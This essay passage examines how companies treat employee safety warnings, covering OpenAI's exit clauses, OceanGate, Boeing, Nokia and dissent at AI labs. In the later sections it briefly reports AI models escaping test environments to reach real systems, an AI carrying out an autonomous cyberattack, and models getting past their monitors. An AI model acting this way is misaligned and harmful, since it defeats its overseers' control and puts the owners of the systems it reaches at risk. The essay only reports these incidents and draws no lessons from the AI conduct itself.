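His choice gives a rough idea of how much that freedom can be worth. If he thought he was certain to lose the equity, he valued being able to speak at nearly $2 million or more. If he thought he had an even chance of losing it, he valued being able to speak at about $1 million or more. Most people would probably value that freedom less, especially if they had no particular criticism in mind.

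OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

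Vox then published documents with both men's signatures. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* interprets the documents as suggesting that Altman did know. A signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew about the company's practices and how involved he was in them, Fortune (2025) reported.

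On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its exit documents and released most former employees from their existing ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

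The reversal fits part of Cable's argument that companies soften harsh standard contracts because they care about their reputation with future recruits. Few employees read such contracts closely, but a company can still suffer when someone makes the terms public, which took about five years at OpenAI.

It is harder to say how much silence the terms caused. One former employee, who had signed and later joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment on the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected any decision, as far as they could recall. The commenter had already sold all their OpenAI shares and had assumed that fair, factual criticism was allowed. Stronger pressures, in this person's experience, were:

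- confidentiality agreements
- the power of AI companies to make life harder for critics' colleagues and collaborators
- researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners

This is one person's recollection, but it comes from someone the agreement was supposed to bind.

The agreement also can't have frightened employees who had never heard of it, and the post claims that many current employees hadn't. It could still have affected them indirectly. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. If former colleagues voiced no criticism, current employees could easily have assumed they had none. Even the release did not immediately correct this impression. One former employee hesitated to mention being released because the agreement's existence was still supposed to be secret.

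According to The Information, some of those affected also turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. SEC rules forbid contracts that stop people from reporting possible securities law violations to the agency.

OpenAI's terms are now much less restrictive. The policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January allows employees to report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first. It defines retaliation as "any adverse action" against someone for using these rights. Its examples include dismissal, demotion and isolation but not the loss of equity, although the general wording seems broad enough to cover it. Confidentiality agreements still bind current and former employees, but they may make legally protected disclosures, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the policy.

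In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that advises AI company insiders, calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind at any leading AI company. But AIWI doubts that employees could enforce all of the policy's promises in court, and it advises anyone considering a report to check their equity agreements for terms that let the company take shares back.

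OpenAI's 2024 promise covered vested equity. Employees who lose their jobs normally lose their unvested equity, so dismissal can still be expensive even for someone who signed no exit agreement. In October 2026, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI disputed their dismissals and warned of a "chilling" effect on employees, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

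## What happens to a warning at OceanGate, Boeing and Nokia

Employees can seldom know how their company will treat a warning, so they look at what happened to the last person who gave one. In the inequality, that person's experience affects both p, the chance that speaking up works, and r, the chance of retaliation. Scholars have studied employee voice for 50 years, but according to Nieberle and Fladerer, they have only recently begun to study its consequences.

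A manager who hears "the hull may be cracked" can treat it as information about the hull, or as a sign that the speaker is disloyal, ignorant or looking for an excuse to delay. A manager who takes it as a sign about the speaker deals with the employee and does nothing about the hull. At Theranos, Balwani responded to reports of failed checks by questioning Cheung's qualifications. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists the managerial practices that researchers most often link to silence, including treating dissent as disloyalty in promotion decisions and routinely failing to respond to suggestions.

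### Lochridge's inspection at OceanGate

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its pilot was Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built it. The hull was a carbon-fibre tube glued to titanium ends, and no outside body had certified it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes in detail how OceanGate treated people who raised concerns.

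David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, became OceanGate's director of marine operations in 2016. He was responsible for the safety of crew and clients, but said that Rush and the director of engineering largely sidelined him. OceanGate asked him to inspect the new submersible before the engineers handed it over to his team. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report on 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and argued against using the craft in trials until the company had dealt with them.

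The next day Lochridge met for just over two hours with the director of engineering, the chief operating officer, a human resources representative and Rush. Lochridge argued for more tests of the hull. Rush, who recorded the meeting, said he understood the risk and called the dives "one of the safest things I will ever do", according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*.

OceanGate fired Lochridge on 23 January. The company wrote in the dismissal letter that he and Rush were "at an impasse" over the hull, and it never formally responded to the report. Engineers could have checked the report's 26 items one by one, but the company described the problem as a disagreement between two people, which Rush could end by firing Lochridge.

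In February Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Coast Guard's dates place this complaint after his dismissal, so he lost his job after raising a warning inside the company, not for going to the government. Some news accounts, including Whistleblower Network News' *Titanic submersible whistleblower reportedly faced retaliation for raising concerns to OSHA*, put the complaint first.

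OceanGate asked Lochridge in March to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 in legal costs, the BBC reports. In June it sued him for giving confidential information to OSHA. The OSHA investigator considered the lawsuit a "big red flag" but had a backlog of other cases and never began the investigation. Lochridge withdrew his complaint on 13 December 2018, saying he and his wife wanted the ordeal to be over. The day before, Rush had dived alone in Titan to 3,939 metres, and OceanGate announced that the dive completely validated its "innovative engineering".

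Lochridge later testified that an OSHA investigation might have prevented the deaths, according to the Manila Bulletin's *A key employee says the Titan sub tragedy could have been prevented*. The Coast Guard also calls the case a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic expeditions. But OceanGate found a crack in the hull he had inspected, retired it, and built the one that later imploded.

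### A refusal that worked

The director of engineering helped bring about the discovery of that crack. In spring 2019 he told Rush that the hull was flexing too much and that alarms pointed to possible structural problems. Rush wanted his approval for that summer's Titanic expedition, but the director refused, and Rush had to schedule more test dives.

An outside submersible operator who joined a dive in April heard sounds like gunshots from one part of the hull and emailed Rush that they suggested a local flaw. On 29 May, a pilot inspecting the hull before another dive shone a flashlight behind its lining and found a crack about four feet long, and OceanGate never took that hull to the Titanic.

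In the Coast Guard's account, the director of engineering's refusal came closest to a successful warning. He could withhold the approval Rush wanted, while Lochridge could only write a report. An independent technical authority would give engineers this power formally.

OceanGate told customers that it had cancelled the expedition because the support ship had withdrawn, which was true but left out the crack in the hull. A former intern said employees were told to keep the crack secret. In July OceanGate fired the director of engineering, who had refused to approve the hull. By his account, Rush told him that two board members thought he should have known the hull was compromised, that either he or Rush had to go, and that "It's not going to be me".

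In 2022 a contractor complained about errors in Titan's navigation system and passed on passengers' concerns about a loud bang they had heard during an ascent. A director at OceanGate told her that she had a bad attitude and no "explorer mindset", adding, "we're innovative and we're cowboys". The company sent her home before her contract ended. Of OceanGate's responses to warnings, this one comes closest to the heroic founder narrative, because it treated caution as a character flaw and did not address the bang.

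The Coast Guard lists OceanGate's firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, among eight primary causes of the disaster. Employees feared for their careers at the company and in the wider submersible industry, where others might see them as difficult.

One dismissal can be enough to stop a colleague from giving a warning. Suppose the battery engineer based her r of 0.1 on ten earlier warnings, one of which led to retaliation. If the company now fires an eleventh person for giving a warning, her estimate of r rises to 2 in 11, or 0.18. With the other numbers unchanged, the right side of the inequality rises from 5 to about 8.3, above the 6 on the left, and she keeps quiet. She would have to see six more people give warnings without retaliation before she spoke up again. She may never hear of those warnings, because a dismissal is much easier to notice than a calm conversation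 about a defect.

Companies also lose people who could have noticed the next problem. By 2023 OceanGate no longer had a director of engineering. Three of the hull's eight acoustic sensors had recorded nothing during a series of dives in 2022, and the previous director of engineering told investigators he had not known this.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) emphasizes other problems, including inadequate engineering, flawed analysis of the monitoring data and insufficient regulation. Poor engineering could have destroyed the submersible even if every employee had felt free to object. But the two explanations are compatible, since OceanGate dismissed or ignored several of the people who tried to correct the engineering.

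It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from investors. The Coast Guard thinks pressure from investors and customers probably kept the 2019 tests going. But Rush was the primary investor, and passengers' fees, some paid years in advance, went straight into running costs. He may have needed to reassure his customers more than anyone else.

### Boeing's factories and inspectors

Boeing is more than a century old, and no founder has run it for generations. Two of its 737 MAX jets crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings.

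Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted employees were rushing to meet the schedule, but production continued. Pierson was worried about the quality of the work, not MCAS. He later told Congress that when he said the armed forces had stopped work over lesser problems, the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

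After the first crash, pilots from the American Airlines union pressed Boeing executives for quick action on MCAS. One executive replied that Boeing did not want to rush a fix and get it wrong. The concern was reasonable, because a badly tested change could also cause a crash, but it made the pilots' request sound like a request to compromise safety. The second crash came less than four months after this exchange.

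Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management in 2020. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Koenig (2024) reported that even employees who check aircraft doubted that they could raise issues without fear of retaliation.

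The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to Boeing, so some of these employees make decisions on the regulator's behalf while Boeing pays them. Boeing had reorganised their management, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but the FAA panel found that it could still occur, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines whom Boeing furloughs (sends home without pay). A small raise or a low ranking harms an engineer less than being fired, but it is harder to prove that a warning was the reason.

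Employees may also stay silent because the reporting system is confusing. The panel found that Boeing's safety procedures and training were complicated and kept changing. It concluded that confusion about the safety programmes might discourage reports, according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, responded by urging employees to "use their voices to speak up".

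The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including 44 for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who worked on the regulator's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

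The panel's evidence supports the claim that employees were afraid to report problems, but not that Boeing's share price caused the fear. Congress had not asked the panel to explain the crashes or measure the influence of investors. Pierson's account comes closer to linking the fear to the share price, though a private company also has to make a profit.

### Fear at Nokia

The Finnish phone maker Nokia sold half the world's smartphones in 2007. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and it later left the phone business. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) looked for the reasons through 76 interviews, mostly with managers but also with a few engineers and outside experts.

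Nokia's top managers knew about the iPhone a year before its launch. They feared competitors and shareholders, and one said that an executive who missed the quarterly targets would not stay an executive for long. They responded by demanding new phones faster. Middle managers were mostly less afraid of Apple, but they feared their own bosses. Many had seen or heard of executives shouting at people, and one executive had hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it.

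When middle managers did object, top managers often preferred someone who promised more. A software executive who would not agree to impossible schedules lost some of his responsibilities, while "some young, fast-talking guy" said he could do the work. Another manager recalled that critics did not seem "genuinely committed" to the company.

Some people at Nokia learned to hide problems. One supervisor had an employee move the data points on a chart to make progress look better. Units that expected to be late waited for another unit to admit a delay first. Phones came out one or two years late, but people always said they were a month or two away, so top managers never started improvements that would have taken six months.

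One software leader was much less afraid. He had worked at Nokia for over 15 years and earned millions of euros, so he had little to lose by confronting top managers, and he did. But Nokia "completely sidelined" him, according to another manager. An engineer with a low L may be willing to speak up, but this doesn't raise p if her bosses won't listen.

Nokia is also evidence that a story told outside a company can mislead its employees. A top manager knew that Nokia needed to replace its operating system, Symbian, but feared that saying so publicly would hurt sales. Executives instead played down Apple and Google in public, partly to keep employees confident. These statements and good news from the stock market reassured middle managers, many of whom believed that Nokia's phones were better than the iPhone. People who might have demanded a change of course saw less reason for one.

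Vuori and Huy conducted the interviews between 2012 and 2014, when managers may have wanted to blame their former bosses. They therefore asked people at different levels about the same events and compared the answers with documents from the time, including a 2007 consultant's report that mentioned a lack of courage. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings. The 294 who didn't reply may have disagreed or ignored the email.

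The warnings at Nokia concerned delays and weak software, so we can't infer from them whether the same managers would have hidden a physical danger. But the study supports the objection that the inequality leaves out fear. One manager, who compared hiding a problem to putting off a visit to the dentist, knew that it would hurt him more later but was too afraid to speak up.

Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* describes later research by Vuori and Huy on how a new board, appointed in 2012, got Nokia's top managers to express opinions they had suppressed.

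### A company that encouraged people to speak

Employees may stay silent for reasons other than fear, even when a company encourages frankness. In *Speaking up, falling silent*, Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck (2026) followed a newly established technology company for six years. The company had a candid speak-up climate and let employees manage themselves, but some roles were more clearly defined than others, and men and women tended to work in different, isolated roles. Together, these conditions could lead some groups to speak up while others stayed silent, and could lead to shared beliefs about whose knowledge counted.

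Something similar may have happened to Lochridge. He was a pilot in charge of operations, and his warning concerned the hull, which was the engineers' responsibility. Rush and the director of engineering may have discounted the warning partly for that reason. But the director of engineering was later dismissed, which shows that working in the responsible department gave little protection.

Einola and colleagues studied how a toxic culture develops at one company, not what happens to safety warnings. Their finding is still a problem for anyone who measures openness by how much employees talk. The battery company could hold lively meetings where the founder and the software team argue freely, while nobody takes the test technicians seriously.

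### What the founder's story adds

| | OceanGate | Boeing | Nokia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder story | Explorers and innovators led by a founder who piloted his own submersible | None | None |
| Investor pressure | Some, but the founder was the primary investor and customers paid in advance | Profits and delivery schedules at a public company | Quarterly targets |
| Channel available | Written reports and a mission director, with Rush making the final decisions | Several confusing reporting systems | Regular meetings with top managers |
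| Response to warnings | Dismissals and a lawsuit | Production continued, and employees feared retaliation | Critics lost influence, and others hid problems |
| Outcome | Five deaths | 346 deaths in two crashes | Loss of the smartphone business |

Boeing and Nokia show that hierarchy, fear and a tight schedule can discourage warnings even without a heroic founder. Nokia's managers treated critics as uncommitted, much as critics at OceanGate were said to lack an "explorer mindset".

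At Nokia, middle managers filtered warnings before they reached the top, and the top managers knew too little about software to notice. At OceanGate, the warnings reached Rush in person and in writing, and he rejected them. A hands-on founder can be harder to mislead. Vuori and Huy make this point about Steve Jobs, who frightened Apple's managers but understood the iPhone too well for them to deceive him about it. But a founder who knows the facts can still misjudge them, so someone else must be able to overrule him.

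Nobody at OceanGate could reliably overrule Rush. The safety manual let the mission director cancel a dive, but the mission director reported to Rush. In July 2021, about 3,800 metres down, Titan's weights failed to drop, and the mission director repeatedly told Rush to release the whole weight tray so that the submersible could rise. Rush refused because the company had no spare tray. He proposed waiting on the sea floor for up to 24 hours until corroding metal parts released the emergency weights, but eventually relented. Several employees told the Coast Guard that Rush was in effect the chief executive, the safety officer and the main pilot.

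This was mostly a matter of control, which a founder can have without a heroic story, though the story may have helped Rush gain control or made it seem natural. Because he was willing to risk his own life, the story may also have made an employee who questioned the hull seem to lack his courage, although his willingness only proved that he believed in the hull. I expect people would find that harder to argue with than a manager's concern about a deadline, but the OceanGate case can't confirm it, because Rush's story, his control and the company's shortage of money were all present at once.

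### Warnings that nobody remembers

Like Theranos, these companies attracted investigators because something had gone wrong, and looking only at such cases makes it seem that companies usually ignore warnings. Suppose that engineers at many companies give 1,000 serious warnings, and the companies ignore 200. If disaster follows one in ten of the ignored warnings and one in a hundred of the others, there will be 20 disasters after ignored warnings and 8 after the rest. Investigators who study all 28 disasters will find that 71 percent followed an ignored warning, even though companies ignored only 20 percent of the warnings.

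Researchers have to ask engineers about ordinary work to find the other warnings. That is how Widder and colleagues learned about the crane company that heeded a warning about its simulations.

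## AI companies that warn investors of danger

Some AI companies tell investors that AI may turn out to be catastrophic, and that careful people like them should therefore build it. A researcher at one of these companies who reports that a model is dangerous may only be repeating what the founders have said for years. By contrast, Theranos told investors that its machine worked, and OceanGate announced that a dive had validated its engineering, so anyone who reported a fault at either company contradicted its public claims.

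### Extinction among the risk factors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned investors about the dangers of AI in its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself before first selling shares to the public. In the version it filed in October 2026, it wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could undermine that work.

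Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and a long list helps protect them from shareholders who later complain that they weren't warned, so length alone doesn't prove unusual honesty. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, as Ortutay (2026) found in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But the founders also made safety part of the sales pitch, which nobody required. In a letter to prospective shareholders, they wrote that they had started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay considers the combination of enormous risk and potential to be, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

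*Two Anthropics*, a blog essay, explains why people who fear AI would build it. Anthropic's founders argued that powerful AI was coming whether or not careful companies took part, so careful companies had to be among the leaders. They also expected competition on safety to make rivals improve, in a "race to the top". All seven founders had worked at OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Their concern about safety thus led them to create a new competitor, which now has to keep up with its rivals.

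Commentators disagree about how frank the prospectus is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls it unusually candid. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that it mentions existential risk only briefly. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Employees can therefore use the prospectus to argue either for slowing down or for speeding up.

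### Permission to speak, or a reason to hurry

Suppose a researcher at an AI company that warns investors of danger finds that a model can sometimes escape its test environment. The company's investor narrative could make her either more or less willing to raise the concern.

A company's warning to investors that AI is dangerous could make an engineer there more willing to raise safety concerns. Colleagues can hardly call her disloyal for saying AI is dangerous when the chief executive says so too. Nobody expects her to believe the product is safe, so the warning doesn't lower q, her estimate of the probability of harm. It may lower r, the chance of retaliation, and S, the social penalty for speaking.

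The engineer's managers could instead agree with her completely and continue anyway. They may say that if the company pauses, a less careful rival will take the lead, so the danger she has found is a reason to stay ahead. This argument reduces B, what preventing the harm is worth to her, because a rival might cause the same harm anyway.

The two effects can occur together. With the original invented numbers, the left side of the inequality was 6 and the right side was 5. Suppose the company's openness halves r to 0.05 and S to 0.5. The right side then falls to 2.5. The left side shrinks in proportion to the chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway.

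| Chance that a rival would cause the same harm | Left side | Does she speak at an ordinary company (right side 5)? | Does she speak at the open company (right side 2.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 percent | 3 | No | Yes |
| 80 percent | 1.2 | No | No |

The argument that rivals will build the technology anyway should discourage engineers from calling for a stop more than from reporting a fault someone can fix. If an engineer persuades her company to stop training new models, a rival may well train similar ones. Rivals' behaviour hardly matters if she wants the company to close a hole in its own test environment, since none of them will close it. This would fit what Widder and colleagues found among software engineers, whose success in raising concerns depended on how much of the business a concern called into question.

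### Seven hundred signatures for Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff have confronted the people in charge before. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised them jobs. They also complained that the board had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

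The employees had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But they also had other reasons to sign the letter. The board had explained very little, the company seemed about to collapse, and many of them admired Altman. The signatures don't show how much each reason mattered.

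The signatures also don't show what everyone believed. Once nine in ten colleagues have signed, a missing name stands out, and some people may have signed to avoid trouble, as Havel's greengrocer did when he displayed his slogan.

The letter was a collective demand, not a safety warning, and it supported Altman, whom investors also wanted back. An employee who privately thought the board had a point about him would have learned that almost everyone around her sided with him. That would probably have raised S for any later concern involving him.

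### The right to warn

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government, according to which workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. One co-author told TIME that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The workers had confided in outside researchers, but it is unclear whether they had also told their managers.

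Three months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report violations, didn't help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

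The four signatories of the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned publicly for years that AI could be extremely dangerous, but these four evidently did not think this made it safe for them to raise concerns under their own names. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind at the time, signed by name.

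The two letters' signature counts, 13 and 700, are hard to compare because the letters asked for very different things. The 700 signers wanted to save their company and had been promised other jobs. The 13 were criticising how AI companies treat their own staff, and they weren't trying to recruit as many colleagues as possible. Their letter is better evidence that some staff were afraid than of how many were.

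### A dismissal with two explanations

Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies the allegation.

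Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, present the case as part of a pattern. They don't establish that OpenAI retaliated. But as they point out, almost nobody could prove it if the company had, and other employees decide for themselves whether it did.

A dismissal can keep the battery engineer silent even if she is unsure whether a warning caused it. One clear dismissal for a warning raised her r from 0.1 to 0.18. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the warning was the reason, she might count the dismissal as half a case. Her r is then 1.5 in 11, or about 0.14, and the right side of the inequality is about 6.5, still above the 6 on the left. Even if the company was telling the truth about the dismissal, it won't hear her warning, and it can't easily correct her belief without publishing the details of a personnel dispute.

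This episode most closely resembles the usual problem of an employee objecting to a particular launch, although she was an executive, not an engineer. Her objection had little to do with the dangers that AI companies like to discuss with investors. A company may be glad to talk about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving in ten years, but much less glad to hear that a product due this spring could harm children.

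### Coxon leaves before his shares vest

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

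Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its employees have to stay for six before any shares vest. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Sceptics often dismiss AI companies' warnings about extinction as marketing, but this makes his warning harder to dismiss that way. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising.

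The researcher who resigned from Anthropic also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation is therefore no evidence that Anthropic ignored a report from him about a particular fault. As Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he didn't call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure on it, and he objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

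The reaction inside Anthropic supports the idea that the company's story makes people feel free to speak. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. That hardly contradicted chief executive Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. But Hubinger also criticized his own employer's progress, writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* still described him as Anthropic's head of alignment science.

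A Theranos laboratory director who posted that the Edison might kill patients would probably have been fired. Hubinger, however, is a senior figure whose job is to work on this problem, and a new engineer on a product team might not feel as free to post such a warning.

Amodei's response supports both predictions. He wrote that he mostly agreed with Coxon and called on the whole industry to slow down, but he also set out a plan under which, as paddo puts it, the company would keep building. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made clear in its prospectus a few weeks later that it would not slow down on its own, though it would let outside evaluators work inside the company.

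Coxon's account of his colleagues also fits the second prediction. He says researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead.

The same reasoning had already led Anthropic, in February 2026, to drop its promises to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, who said that such promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The essay treats this as a serious argument, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to developers with weaker protections. It adds that GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards. However, the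 change probably lowers p, the chance that speaking up works, for an employee who thinks the company should stop, because she can no longer point to a written promise.

### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. Daniela Amodei, its president, told the audience at the Nasdaq that Anthropic's "safety-first" culture set it apart. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

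A day before trading began, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the coalition accused Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. If so, the story told to investors also helps recruit employees, some of whom may then feel that working at Anthropic is already their contribution to safety.

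Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to that vision. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Dario Amodei promised after the listing not to speed up training and release until the company was confident that its models were safe, and not to give in to pressure from business or politicians.

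A stock market listing could change what employees are willing to say. The State of AI, a website, argues that talking about existential risk had unusually little downside for Anthropic, because it made the company stand out. In a prospectus, officers and directors have to sign their names to what the company says about that risk. Shareholders have now seen the general warning, so an employee who repeats it does little damage. A specific, unpublished fault could move the share price, which gives managers a new reason to keep it quiet and lawyers a new reason to insist that the company disclose it. It is too early to know which of these pressures matters more.

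Five days after the listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on debates inside both companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

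An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Arguments about whether to train new models at all show that employees can raise even fundamental objections inside these companies. But employees who felt that executives were listening would have less reason to talk to a journalist, which suggests that raising objections internally has limited influence. The article doesn't show how common the worries are. Even if all of the roughly two dozen sources worked at Anthropic, they would make up only about half a percent of its staff.

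### Google, Meta and xAI

Evidence from other developers is much thinner. Axios notes that researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, though after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure, like Coxon's, was more a warning about the technology than a complaint about his employer.

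Meta has reported that its AI carried out an autonomous cyberattack, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Meta's disclosure doesn't show whether any employee had foreseen the danger.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, so xAI's story resembles Anthropic's in that respect. xAI's best-known critics in the industry have worked for its competitors. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a published safety report. Employees risk little by criticising a rival, and doing so supports the claim that their own company is more careful.

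The larger number of public warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't prove that their investor narratives encourage staff to speak. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and they were already worried when they joined. Journalists also pay more attention to a warning from a company that has promised to be careful. If few people at Meta or xAI complain in public, the rest may be content, afraid to speak or less concerned about this kind of risk.

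A study could separate these explanations by following researchers who change employers. If they reported more faults after moving from a company that rarely mentions danger to one that often does, the company's story or management would be a more likely cause than the researchers' personalities.

### Warnings that changed a decision

AI companies have changed some decisions after warnings or accidents. In the best-documented reversal, OpenAI dropped the exit terms in its contracts within days of press reports about them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. According to AP, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

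The two pauses followed incidents. Anthropic's delay could have begun with an engineer telling a manager that the security wasn't good enough, or managers could have planned it without hearing from anyone. No public account traces either decision to a concern an employee raised.

Employees are also freer to talk about the industry than about a particular fault. Coxon could tell millions of people that AI might kill them without revealing a trade secret, whereas an engineer who described how one unreleased model gets past its monitors would probably break a confidentiality agreement and might help someone misuse the model. Public dissent from AI companies' employees is therefore bound to be mostly general, whatever they report in private.

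Frequent public statements by employees do not show that internal reporting works. People may post because nobody inside would listen, or because it is easier to call the whole industry reckless than to tell their own manager to cancel a test. Resignations are also weak evidence that internal reporting fails, since an employee can resign because she thinks the company shouldn't be building the technology at all, even if it fixed every fault she reported.

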